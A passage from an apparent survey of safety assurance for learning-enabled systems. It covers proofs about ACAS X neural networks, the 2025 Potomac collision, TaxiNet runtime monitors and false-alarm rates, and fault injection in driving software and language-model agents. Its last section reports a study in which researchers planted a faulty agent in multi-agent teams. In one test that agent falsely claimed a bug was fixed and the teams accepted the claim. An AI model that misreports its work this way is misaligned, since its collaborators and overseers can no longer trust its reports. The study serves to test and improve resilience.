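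Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022), in *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, relaxed that assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft makes its own decisions. They proved conditions under which a safe manoeuvre exists whatever the other aircraft does within its limits. This result is stronger, but safety still depends on ACAS X choosing a safe manoeuvre.

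### Proofs about neural networks

The score table takes up a lot of memory, so researchers have trained neural networks to imitate it. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) reports that a network can reduce the storage a thousandfold and perform about as well in simulation. But engineers can't read a network entry by entry as they can a table, and the network can give an unexpected answer between two tested inputs.

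In 2017, Katz and colleagues showed how to prove properties of such networks. Their program, *Reluplex* (2017), handles networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A tiny network with two units shows the idea:

y = max(0, x − 2) − max(0, x − 5).

One can prove that y never exceeds 3 for any of the infinitely many inputs by checking three cases, according to which units are on. If x is below 2, both units are off and y = 0. If x is between 2 and 5, y = x − 2, which is at most 3. If x is above 5, y = (x − 2) − (x − 5) = 3.

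A network with 270 units has 2²⁷⁰ on-off combinations, more than 10⁸¹, so checking each one is impractical. Reluplex temporarily allows mismatches between the units' inputs and outputs, fixes them as it searches, and splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary. Katz and colleagues used it to verify properties of prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft. These networks were about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies the approach to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

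Reluplex analyses the network alone. It might prove that the network always advises a left turn in a certain situation, but it can't prove that turning left prevents the collision. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) combined limits on the network's outputs with a calculation of everywhere the aircraft could go next. They proved that some networks inspired by ACAS X were safe, but found that encounters could become unsafe when the aircraft could move more freely.

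### Closing the loop

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) show how to reuse proofs like those of Jeannin and colleagues for neural network controllers. They start from a set of rules already proved safe for an unlimited time. These rules define which commands are permissible in each state, but not which of them to choose. A verification program then checks whether the network ever chooses a forbidden command in a state that the proof covers. If it never does, the safety proof also applies to the network.

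The safety rules involve curves, such as the path of an accelerating aircraft, but most verification programs handle only straight lines. Teuber and colleagues approximate the curves with straight segments, then check each apparent violation against the exact curve. One network passed only after this check eliminated the false violations.

The tests covered eight publicly available research networks loosely modelled on ACAS X, each for use after a different previous advisory. With the other aircraft always in level flight, only the networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe. The other six each had between about 5,000 and 49,000 regions of unsafe inputs. In one case, a network switched the advisory from climb to descend, which led to a near collision six seconds later. When the other aircraft could climb or descend, a less complete search found unsafe cases even for the two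 networks that had passed.

The networks are research models, so these failures do not show that ACAS X itself is unsafe. The failures may be most useful for showing engineers where to retrain a network or use a backup controller. The positive results also cover less than the word "safe" suggests. Teuber and colleagues did not check the cases where the network gave no command, so a network that never gave a command would have passed.

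### The Potomac collision

Silence was a problem when an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River on 29 January 2025. They were at about 278 feet, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard died.

The jet's TCAS II worked as designed. About 20 seconds before the collision, it gave the crew a traffic advisory, which warned only that an aircraft was near. FAA guidance prohibited the pilots from manoeuvring on a traffic advisory alone, and they received no command to climb because TCAS inhibits all resolution advisories below 900 feet above the ground during descent. They had to find a dark helicopter against the city lights while turning to land, and they saw it about one second before impact.

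This limit in TCAS rested on an outdated design assumption. It was set because aircraft waiting on the ground used to trigger commands on arriving flights. Modern transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which would remove much of the problem, but the NTSB found that nobody had lowered the limit in response.

The helicopter also was not broadcasting its satellite-derived position. Its transponder could do this every second through a system called ADS-B Out, but it had been given the wrong settings when it was installed. The NTSB concluded that the broadcast would not have given the controller better information, and that it could not have helped the jet's crew because the jet lacked the equipment to receive it (ADS-B In). TCAS was already receiving the helicopter's altitude and estimating its distance and bearing from its transponder replies, but it could not measure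 the bearing precisely enough to show which way the helicopter was heading.

The helicopter had no built-in collision avoidance equipment. A tablet application could have warned its crew 48 seconds before the collision, but Army pilots usually did not watch their tablets on these low routes and could not hear the alerts through their helmets.

The NTSB simulated the accident with newer equipment. ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners, would have given the jet's crew a traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier. It would not have commanded a climb, because it has the same low-altitude limit as TCAS, so even a complete proof that its commands were safe would have made no difference. When investigators lowered the limit to 300 feet, the risk of a near midair collision fell by more than 90%. Wagner reports that giving the helicopter ACAS Xr, a version still under development, reduced the risk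 by more than half with the jet's equipment unchanged.

These results strongly support lowering the limit, but they concern one accident. Changing it for every airport also requires evidence about false alarms on ordinary approaches, where an unnecessary climb could put a jet in the path of other traffic. Airlines cannot make the change quickly because, as of the NTSB's January 2026 report, no aircraft was using ACAS Xa in regular service and manufacturers had no ACAS Xa hardware for this type of jet.

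The NTSB listed the limits of both aircraft's alerting systems as a contributing factor. Its probable cause began with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach and its failure to review the route and act on warnings. The NTSB also blamed excessive reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, the helicopter crew's failure to do so, an overloaded control tower, and the Army's failure to explain altimeter errors that led the crew to fly too high. It made 50 new recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. The FAA had already removed the section of the route near the approach from its charts in March 2025, which keeps helicopters away from the approach whether or not collision avoidance equipment works.

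## TaxiNet: a neural network that must notice unfamiliar images

The neural networks in the ACAS X studies take a handful of numbers as input, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. TaxiNet, an experimental network from Boeing, takes a photograph and estimates where an aircraft is on a taxiway or runway, so that software can steer without a pilot. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a version that uses colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers each. Nobody can specify which combinations of 216,000 numbers show a taxiway, so it is hard even to state what a proof about the network should cover. He, Schumann and Yu write in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* that methods for verifying such networks can often give only relatively weak guarantees.

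Researchers have therefore put much of their effort into monitors that check the network's estimates at runtime. A common approach is to look for out-of-distribution inputs, which are images unlike those the network was trained on.

### From a wrong estimate to a runway excursion

TaxiNet's camera sits on the aircraft's right wing and faces forward. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), the network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline (the cross-track error) and the angle between its nose and the centreline (the heading error). A conventional, handwritten controller turns these estimates into a steering command. Boeing wanted the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

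*SAVER* (2024) gives one such controller for a Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second:

steering angle = −0.74 × cross-track error − 0.44 × heading error.

If positive numbers mean "right", an aircraft 5 metres right of the centreline and pointing 10 degrees to the right gets a command of about −8 degrees, a left turn. A network that always reported a position 3 metres too far to the right would make the controller steer left until the reported position was on the centreline. The controller would then hold the aircraft 3 metres left of the actual centreline. It would be working correctly, but it could not detect the network's mistake.

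A wrong heading estimate can do harm faster. At 5 metres per second, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees off course moves sideways at about 0.9 metres per second. It leaves Boeing's 1.5-metre band in under two seconds and passes the 8-metre taxiway limit used in one of the later studies in about nine seconds. At 25 knots, it reaches that limit in 3.6 seconds.

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) considers a runway excursion, in which an aircraft using this system leaves the side of the runway, at 25 knots, at dusk, on a wet runway in poor visibility. The initiating causes include a malfunctioning controller and centreline markings that are obscured or not visible. Noise in the images can also spoil the steering. In *SAVER*'s test, the Cessna started 5 metres off the centreline with random noise on every pixel. After 100 metres, the likelihood that it was within 1 metre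 of the line was below 90%.

Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, classify the ways a learned component can help cause a hazard. Their four modes are distinguished by whether the component's output is accurate and whether its performance is what developers would expect from their requirements and validation tests. The table illustrates the modes with invented TaxiNet examples.

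| | Accurate output | Output with error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected performance | The network correctly measures the distance to an old centreline that the airport has replaced | The estimate is 2 metres off, which is normal for the network, but the aircraft is already near the edge |
| Unexpected performance | The network correctly follows the centreline towards a parked vehicle that no test included | The network mistakes a long shadow for the centreline, and no test included such shadows |

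The outputs in the left-hand column are easy to overlook because an accuracy score would count both as successes. Smith and colleagues recommend handling the expected modes mainly during development, for example by including known hazards in the training data. Handling the unexpected modes depends more on detection and recovery during operation. A detector of unfamiliar images is best suited to flagging the shadow. It might also flag the parked vehicle, but it is unlikely to flag a 2-metre error on an ordinary image.

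### Ways to detect an untrustworthy image

The simplest detectors measure how far an image is from the training data. Engineers describe each training image by a few properties, such as brightness, and record the usual range. If the average brightness was 120 with a standard deviation of 10, an image at 155 is 3.5 standard deviations away, and the detector raises an alarm. More elaborate versions measure distances between patterns of activity inside the network. A detector that checks one property at a time misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. It can also miss a change in content that doesn't affect the overall look of the image, such as a second painted line.

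Another method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then tries to rebuild it. The monitor computes the average difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones. An autoencoder trained on taxiways should rebuild taxiways well and unfamiliar scenes badly. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* lists variants of this method and an airport image dataset for evaluating them. However, the average counts all pixels equally, so it can miss small but important changes. If 500 pixels of centreline have worn away in a 72,000-pixel image, only 0.7% of the image is affected and the average barely changes, even though the aircraft needed those pixels. Some unfamiliar images, such as smooth grey fog, may also be very easy to rebuild.

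Engineers can instead train several networks on the same task and compare their answers. Five networks that put the aircraft between 0.9 and 1.1 metres right of the centreline agree closely, but if their answers range from 2 metres left to 4 metres right, at least some of them are wrong. However, networks trained on the same images can learn the same mistake, much as the two channels of the A330's flight computers shared a flawed specification. Five networks also need about five times as much computation as one.

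Conformal prediction attaches a calibrated interval to the estimate. Suppose engineers measure the network's error on 99 images it did not train on, and the 90th smallest error is 1.2 metres. The interval is then the network's estimate plus or minus 1.2 metres, and it will contain the true position at least 90% of the time. The monitor raises an alarm when the interval extends past the taxiway's edge. If the network outputs bands such as "far left" instead of metres, the method gives a set of possible bands, and the controller can choose a command that is safe for all of them. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses a simulated taxiing task with five position bands and three heading bands.

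The 90% is an average over all images, so the misses could all occur near the taxiway's edge, where they matter most. The guarantee also requires new images to come from the same source as the 99, so it does not apply in the unfamiliar conditions that worry engineers.

The remaining option is for the monitor to check the network's estimate of cross-track error against one from a different kind of sensor, such as satellite positioning. This can catch a confident mistake on an ordinary image, which the other methods may all miss. However, the second sensor has errors of its own. An inertial unit measures acceleration, and an error of only 0.01 metres per second squared grows to 18 metres of position error in a minute. Satellite positioning does not drift like that, but it needs a correct map to find the centreline.

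The aircraft still needs the network even if satellite positioning can check it, partly because a check can be much less precise than a steering signal. A position accurate to 3 metres is not accurate enough to keep an aircraft within 1.5 metres of a line, but it can show that the aircraft is heading for the grass. The aircraft may also have to keep taxiing when the satellite signal disappears.

### The 2020 demonstration

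TaxiNet became a test case in Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, worked with Stanford University, the University of Minnesota and the Kestrel Institute to build a safety architecture around Boeing's taxiing system. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes this architecture, which followed the same Simplex pattern as the ground-collision case.

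Three monitors estimated the cross-track error without the network. The preferred monitor added up satellite velocity measurements. A second used conventional edge detection to find the centreline, and the architecture switched to it when the satellite signal was missing or less accurate. If both were unavailable, an inertial monitor took over from their last good estimate. This arrangement handles drift well because the edge detector can also reset the satellite-based position. It handles worn paint or glare less well, since either could cause the edge detector and the network to fail at the same time.

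The architecture could issue three commands: normal, slow and halt. It chose between them based on where the aircraft was and where it would stop if it braked immediately. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. The team wanted to avoid unnecessary stops as well as excursions, since a stationary aircraft on a runway is a hazard to others.

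A fourth monitor checked whether the image resembled the training data. Cofer used it to help decide when the aircraft could resume after slowing or halting. An unfamiliar image alone did not stop the aircraft, which was sensible because the detector might raise many false alarms.

To test the architecture, the team deliberately trained a poor network on only morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. They trained another on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The presentation gives no count of runs or unnecessary stops, so it provides evidence that the design can work but little evidence of how reliably it does. Cofer also questions whether the monitors and backup would be easier to verify than the network.

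### A guard inside the network

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues asked how often TaxiNet's errors would take an aircraft off the taxiway. Boeing helped them set two limits. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and must not turn more than 35 degrees from it.

The researchers could not model every possible image, so they replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and sorted the results into five bands of position and three of heading. For each true band, they counted how often the network chose each possible band. A program called PRISM then combined these probabilities with a simple model of the controller and the aircraft to calculate the chance of breaking either limit.

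They also tested a runtime guard that used rules from earlier work linking certain patterns of activity in the network's last layers to errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image produced such a pattern, the guard rejected it and the system took another. After a set number of rejections in a row, the system aborted. About 82% of the images passed.

| Share of images | All images | Images that passed the guard |
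|---|---|---|
| Correct position band | 62% | 66% |
| Correct heading band | 70% | 76% |
| Aircraft far left, placed on the centreline | 38% | 32% |
| Aircraft pointing right, classified as pointing left | 11% | 5% |

The guard made the modelled aircraft less likely to break either limit. Its effect on overall accuracy looks small, and the published counts imply that it removed only about a third of the wrong headings and a quarter of the wrong positions. More usefully, it more than halved the cases in which the network reverses the heading (last row). In those cases the controller can turn the aircraft further the wrong way, and in this model a single such turn breaks the 35-degree limit.

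The third row is more worrying because the network was least reliable when the aircraft was far from the centreline and most needed a correction. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that its training images mostly showed aircraft following the centreline. Even with the guard, it classified nearly a third of the far-left aircraft as being in the middle.

The calculated chance of an abort was very small, but it depends on the assumption that every image has the same 17.9% chance of rejection, regardless of whether the previous one was rejected. The published code allows ten attempts, so the calculated chance of ten rejections in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. On a real taxiway, whatever made the guard reject one image, perhaps a shadow or a dirty lens, would probably still be there a tenth of a second later, making ten rejections far more likely. The analysis also assumes that the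 mix of images never changes, so it cannot show how the guard would perform in new conditions.

### 360 false alarms an hour

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary images, a respectable score on a test set. If the camera takes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, the detector raises 360 false alarms an hour, one every ten seconds. The aircraft would hardly move if it stopped for each one. Combining several tests makes this worse, because four independent tests that each flag 1% of ordinary images together flag nearly 4%, or about 1,400 an hour.

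Most alarms would also be false even with a good detector. If one image in 1,000 is dangerous, and the detector catches 90% of those but flags about 1% of safe images, only about 8% of its alarms are real.

Engineers can raise the threshold so that only very strange images trigger an alarm, but the detector will then miss more of the dangerous ones. Showing that the new threshold is good enough also takes a lot of data. One false alarm every ten hours means one in 360,000 images. If a detector raised no false alarms on a set of 11,108 independent images, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,700, or ten an hour.

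An easier remedy is to act only when an alarm persists. If false alarms on successive images were independent, the chance of three in a row would be one in a million, or about once in 28 hours of taxiing. Waiting for two more images would delay the response to a real alarm by only 0.2 seconds. A detector that misses 10% of dangerous images would often fail to raise three alarms in a row when the danger is real, so designers may prefer to act on three alarms in five images.

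But successive images are nearly identical, and so are their errors. Suppose each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another on the next image. The 360 false alarms then come in about 36 bursts, averaging ten images each, and about 29 of those bursts last for at least three images. Waiting for three images therefore only reduces the false stops from about 36 to 29. To get down to one false stop an hour, the monitor would have to wait for about 35 images, adding 3.4 seconds. At 25 knots and 10 degrees off course, the aircraft would move 7.6 metres sideways in that time, almost the whole 8 metres.

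The system can respond to early alarms with an action that causes little disruption, such as Cofer's slow command. An aircraft that slows down at the first alarm loses a few seconds if the alarm is false. If the alarm is real, the aircraft drifts less while the monitor collects more images. Comparing the estimate with an independent sensor also helps, because a shadow that confuses the camera for several seconds doesn't affect satellite positioning.

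### Unfamiliar does not mean dangerous

A more basic objection is that unfamiliarity may be the wrong thing to detect, because a network can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one. TaxiNet chose the wrong position band for 38% of Păsăreanu and colleagues' images, even though these were meant to be representative of normal operation. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would presumably have accepted most of the images TaxiNet misclassified.

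In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the first half with a simulated cart that balances a pole. They trained a small neural network to push the cart left or right, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. The cart and pole often moved very differently than in training, yet the network kept the pole upright in many of these runs, though stronger gravity tended to cause failures. An alarm triggered by unfamiliar movements would have stopped many runs that were going well.

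The usual reply is that a monitor should predict whether the system is about to make a harmful error. Păsăreanu and colleagues' guard was an early step towards this, since its rules came from known errors. In *Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu (2024) starts from the safety requirement of the whole system, derives the conditions that the network's outputs must meet to satisfy it, and uses those conditions as monitors.

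Lin and colleagues go further and predict the danger itself. Their monitor forecasts a vehicle's path over the next five time steps and calculates its smallest margin to an obstacle. It then subtracts an allowance for forecasting errors and raises an alarm if the result is negative. The allowance comes from adaptive conformal prediction, which keeps adjusting to recent mistakes:

new error target = old error target + 0.005 × (0.1 − miss),

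where "miss" is 1 if the last allowance was too small and 0 otherwise. A lower error target produces a larger allowance. One miss lowers the target by 0.0045 and one success raises it by 0.0005, so the two balance when a tenth of the allowances are too small. This works whatever the conditions, because it makes no assumption about where the data come from. In unfamiliar conditions the allowance can become so large that the monitor raises too many alarms, so the researchers also retrain the forecasting model on cases it got badly wrong.

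Tests of the monitor used a simulated model car in a corridor and a race car in traffic. With five of the model car's 21 lidar beams missing, a monitor without any allowance detected 48% of upcoming collisions, and one with ordinary conformal prediction detected 56%. The full method detected the largest share in nearly every test.

The guarantee is weaker over short runs because it concerns a long-run average. Over 200 steps, the longest run for the model car, the formula permits up to about 20% misses instead of 10%. Starting from a target of 0.1, there could be 23 misses in a row, lasting 2.3 seconds at ten steps a second, before the allowance becomes unlimited.

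Applying this to TaxiNet would be harder still, because Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor has the true positions of the vehicle and every obstacle. TaxiNet's position estimate is in doubt, so a monitor of this kind would need the aircraft's position from another sensor.

The older detectors are still worth keeping because a monitor trained to predict errors learns from those engineers have already collected, and it may be no more reliable than the network in new conditions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses three monitors in sequence. The first checks whether the aircraft is within its operational design domain, the second checks whether the image resembles the training data, and the third checks the network's internal workings for signs of an error.

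One example uses three monitors with a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The first monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the limits of a normal approach. The second measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the image is) and amount of edge detail. The third compares activity in the network's last layer with the patterns that accompanied correct detections in training. The test set had 2,212 images of 79 runways that the network had not trained on, plus 15 altered copies of each image with fog, blur, noise or changed brightness.

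The altered copies keep the original position data, so the first monitor cannot reject them for the fog or blur. Its rules exclude fog, but the dataset contains no weather information to check. Dario and colleagues found that only 64% of the 12,212 training images met the conditions they had specified for the system. They removed the rest; otherwise the second monitor would have learned to treat thousands of out-of-bounds images as familiar.

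Each monitor is scored on the dangerous images it rejects, the dangerous images it misses and the safe images it wrongly rejects. These measures are better than the share of unfamiliar images detected, because under them a monitor gets no credit for rejecting an unfamiliar image that the network would have handled correctly.

### Adding the surroundings

A monitor that examines only images may not notice fog until it has degraded them. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, add direct measurements of the surroundings. Their example is a car that parks itself after the driver leaves it at a drop-off area. A neural network detects obstacles, and the car brakes if one is too close. The car must not collide with a pedestrian while the car is moving.

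The analysis begins with a fault tree that traces a collision with a pedestrian back to conditions the car can measure, such as fog, rain, lighting, the sun's angle and the car's speed. A Bayesian network, a diagram that gives the probability of each event for every combination of its causes, then links these conditions to uncertainty in the data and in the neural network. As the car drives, its sensors supply the current conditions, and the Bayesian network calculates how likely the obstacle detector is to work correctly.

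Suppose the detector is right 99% of the time in clear air and 90% in fog, and the sensors indicate an 80% chance of fog. The estimate is then 0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 90%, or about 92%. The method also calculates a variance, which shows how uncertain the estimate is. An estimate of 92% is more reliable if it is based on thousands of foggy test images than if it is based on 20.

This gives the car a reason for its low confidence, which an image detector usually cannot provide. The reason can suggest a response, such as driving more slowly in fog. But like any fault tree, the method covers only conditions that somebody thought of. A strange object in clear daylight would leave the estimate high unless the part of the model that covers the neural network's uncertainty detected it.

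The limits on each condition need checking too. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine them with decision trees, which learn rules from simulated drives. One rule applies in heavy rain at speeds above about 57 km/h, which is unusually fast for a car that is parking. It accepts visibility of up to about 2,600 metres and rejects anything clearer, which implies that the car is safer in thicker fog. The simulated drives probably contained few examples of that combination, so the decision tree learned a chance pattern in the data. An engineer would have to catch the mistake before a monitor used the rule.

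## Breaking parts on purpose: fault injection in driving software and language-model agents

Broken parts seldom appear in the data collected from a car, so engineers use fault injection to create the missing examples. They deliberately corrupt or disable a component, usually in simulation, and observe what the whole system does.

### Why waiting takes too long

Suppose an event has probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no events in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, engineers need enough event-free trials to bring this chance down to 5%. For small p, that means

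n ≈ 3/p.

The earlier bound of 1 in 560 on failed Auto GCAS recoveries follows from this rule. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to road deaths. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

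Fleets have grown since then. If 4,000 cars, roughly Waymo's present fleet, drove ten hours a day at the same speed, they would cover 275 million miles in about nine months. But the public would be in and around the cars while the evidence was being collected. Martyn Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a reply on an engineers' mailing list, points out that for a comparison with human drivers, the cars must also face the same range of conditions, with the same frequency, as those drivers do.

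Fault injection saves time by making a rare fault happen in every trial. Suppose a car's camera goes blank once in 100,000 miles, and engineers want 95% confidence that this causes a crash less than once in 500 times. They need to observe 1,500 such failures without a crash. That would take 150 million miles on the road, while 1,500 ten-minute simulations would take one computer about ten days. Multiplying the two rates gives less than one crash from this cause in 50 million miles. The accuracy of this result depends on how well engineers have estimated the rate of camera failures and how closely the simulated failure resembles the real one.

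### Designing an experiment

An experimenter has to make five choices, shown here with examples from the studies below.

| Choice | Driving software | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fault model (what goes wrong) | The throttle command jumps to its maximum | A database returns only some of the rows |
| Place | The output of the control software | One named tool |
| Time | When a pedestrian first comes into view | The first time the agent calls the tool |
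| Duration | One camera frame, or 30 in a row | Once, or on every retry |
| Outcome measure | Smallest distance to an obstacle | Final answer compared with the correct one |

The timing of a fault can determine the result, as it did with the Qantas data spikes, which got through the filter only at a particular interval. The number of faults matters too. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes a benchmark that sets a probability of failure for each step of a task, so longer tasks encounter more faults. If each step has a 10% chance of failure, a ten-step task has a 65% chance of at least one fault.

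The fault model usually needs the most thought. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts the faults of cameras, lidars and radars into four basic categories (hardware, environment, calibration and software) and a fifth for combinations. Its toolkit adds these faults to recorded sensor data. One example combines a broken camera lens with condensation, and another fog with a lidar that has lost part of its field of view. Driving software might cope with either problem alone but not with both, so testing them separately could miss the failure.

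### Finding the dangerous moments

A false throttle command may do nothing on an empty road and cause a crash a second after another car cuts in. Random injection therefore spends most of its time on harmless moments. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a tool called DriveFI to find the dangerous ones. It gives each scene, meaning one camera frame, a score:

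safety potential = safe distance − stopping distance.

The safe distance is how far the car can travel without hitting anything. The stopping distance is how far it would travel while braking at the highest comfortable rate. The tool calculates both distances forwards and sideways. A positive score means the car can still stop in time.

In one example, a car is travelling at 33.5 m/s (75 mph) when another vehicle starts to move into its lane, which cuts the score from 20 metres to 2. DriveFI then changes the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6. The car accelerates and can no longer avoid a crash. If the car can brake at 5 m/s², a plausible figure, an extra 0.3 m/s of speed uses up the remaining 2 metres.

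DriveFI chooses its faults as follows:

1. It runs a simulated drive without faults and records the software's main variables in every scene.
2. It uses a Bayesian network to link these variables over three successive time steps, following the flow of data through the software. The researchers train the network on normal drives and on drives with random faults.
3. For each scene and type of fault, it sets one variable to a false value and keeps the recorded values of everything the fault cannot affect.
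4. It predicts the car's most likely speed and direction at the next step, then recalculates the stopping distance.
5. If the score was positive and falls to zero or below, it lists the fault as critical. The researchers then test the listed faults in the full simulator.

Jha and colleagues applied this to three simulated city drives controlled by Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. Each drive had 2,400 scenes, and they considered 41 types of fault in each scene. In under four hours, DriveFI found 561 critical faults. In the simulator, 460 of these led to a hazard, defined as coming within a metre of an obstacle or leaving the lane. These were concentrated in 68 of the 7,200 scenes, typically when the software first registered a pedestrian or when the car began to brake. On the one drive with no vehicle ahead or behind, DriveFI found no critical faults.

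By contrast, Jha and colleagues injected 5,000 random faults over several weeks without causing a hazard. The software receives new sensor data several times a second, so it usually corrects a brief error before the car has moved far. Longer faults were more dangerous. In one run, 30 false throttle commands in a row left the car too little time to stop.

The comparison somewhat overstates DriveFI's advantage. By the 3/p rule, 5,000 harmless injections suggest that fewer than 1 in 1,670 such faults is hazardous. But DriveFI's 460 hazards came from about 295,000 possible faults, or 1 in 640, so the random injections must have come from a less dangerous mix. Nearly half of the random injections flipped bits in graphics processors running different driving software, made by NVIDIA, on motorways. Jha and colleagues also claim that DriveFI is 3,690 times faster than simulating every fault, but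 this leaves out the 54 hours they spent simulating the faults on DriveFI's list. With those hours included, it is about 250 times faster, which is still a very large speedup.

Newer tools also search for damaging faults inside neural networks. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* (2026) looks for the most damaging bits to flip, and the most damaging moments to flip them, in the network that drives OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. A network with ten million 16-bit weights, for example, would have 160 million bits. A one-minute drive with 6,000 possible moments for each flip would give nearly a trillion combinations, far too many to simulate. The search therefore adds one flip at a time, choosing whichever raises a damage score most, though it could miss two flips that are harmful only together.

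*FaultGene* (2026) uses a language model to write fault tests for two kinds of driving software. One has separate stages for perception, planning and control, and the other uses a single neural network to turn camera images directly into steering commands. Testers can corrupt the list of obstacles in the first kind, but the second has no such list, so they have to damage the images, the network or the steering command.

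DriveFI searches for the worst faults, and 82% of the faults it selected caused hazards. That percentage measures how well the search finds dangerous faults. Engineers cannot estimate the risk to passengers from such a search alone, because they also need to know how often each fault occurs in service.

### Teams with one faulty member

A language-model agent uses a language model, the technology behind chatbots, to decide which tools to call, such as a database or a booking service, and what to do with the results. Its neighbouring systems are those tools and any other agents it works with.

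In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one faulty agent into each of six teams. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or corrupted its messages directly. The teams used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o for tasks in coding, arithmetic, translation and judging text. The table shows the average loss for each team structure, on a scale from 0 to 100.

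| Structure | How the agents communicate | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | One agent oversees others, who also talk to each other | 5.5 points |
| Flat | All agents talk to each other | 10.5 points |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7 points |

Huang and colleagues think that hierarchical teams did best because the agent at the top sees several versions of an answer and can reject a bad one. In a linear team, a mistake passes down the line with fewer chances of correction. The structures ranked the same for both models and both ways of introducing mistakes. The sizes of the losses are less certain, since the paper's conclusion gives both 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical teams without explaining the difference. Each structure was tested with only two teams, and one linear team and one flat team did only coding, where faulty agents did the most harm.

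Checking helped a great deal. One linear team's coding score fell from 76.2 to 43.3 when its coder's instructions were faulty. It recovered to 75.0 when Huang and colleagues told every agent to challenge the work it received and added an inspector to correct messages. But agents could be easy to mislead. In one test, an agent found a bug, the faulty agent returned the same code with a comment claiming the bug was fixed, and the team accepted it. All six teams were vulnerable to this trick.

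### Loud and silent failures

A tool fails loudly if it returns an error message, such as a timeout or a refusal of access, and silently if it returns plausible but wrong data, like the data the 737 MAX's vane sent to MCAS. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 400 simulated tasks, such as finding a share price in euros. Each task was run once without faults and once under each of four kinds of failure, for 2,000 test cases. Some failures disappeared when the agent tried the tool again, and others were permanent. The table shows nine models' average recovery rate after a general warning that tools might fail.

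| | Temporary failure | Permanent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Loud | 81% | 38% |
| Silent | 28% | 18% |

To recover, the agent had to retry after a temporary failure and find another route after a permanent one, or stop if there was none. Retrying is easy after an error message, but after a silent failure the agent has to retry a tool that appeared to work.

Recovery rates do not show whether an agent missed the fault or detected it and responded badly. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured the two cases separately in 1,920 trials with six models on 24 tasks. The faults were timeouts, missing tools, renamed parameters and corrupted values, such as a number changed by 20% to 60%. Agents flagged 91.3% of the loud failures but only 58.8% of the silent ones.

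Even the lower figure overstates how often the agents detected failures, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked. If they were equally likely to raise false alarms when the data was corrupted, they actually detected only about 44% of the silent failures.

Corrupted values barely changed how often the tasks ended in the right state. However, the corruption affected only what the agent read, so the agent could still give the user a wrong figure while leaving every file and booking correct. Because language models vary from run to run, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Among the four faults, only a missing tool clearly reduced this, to 39.9%.

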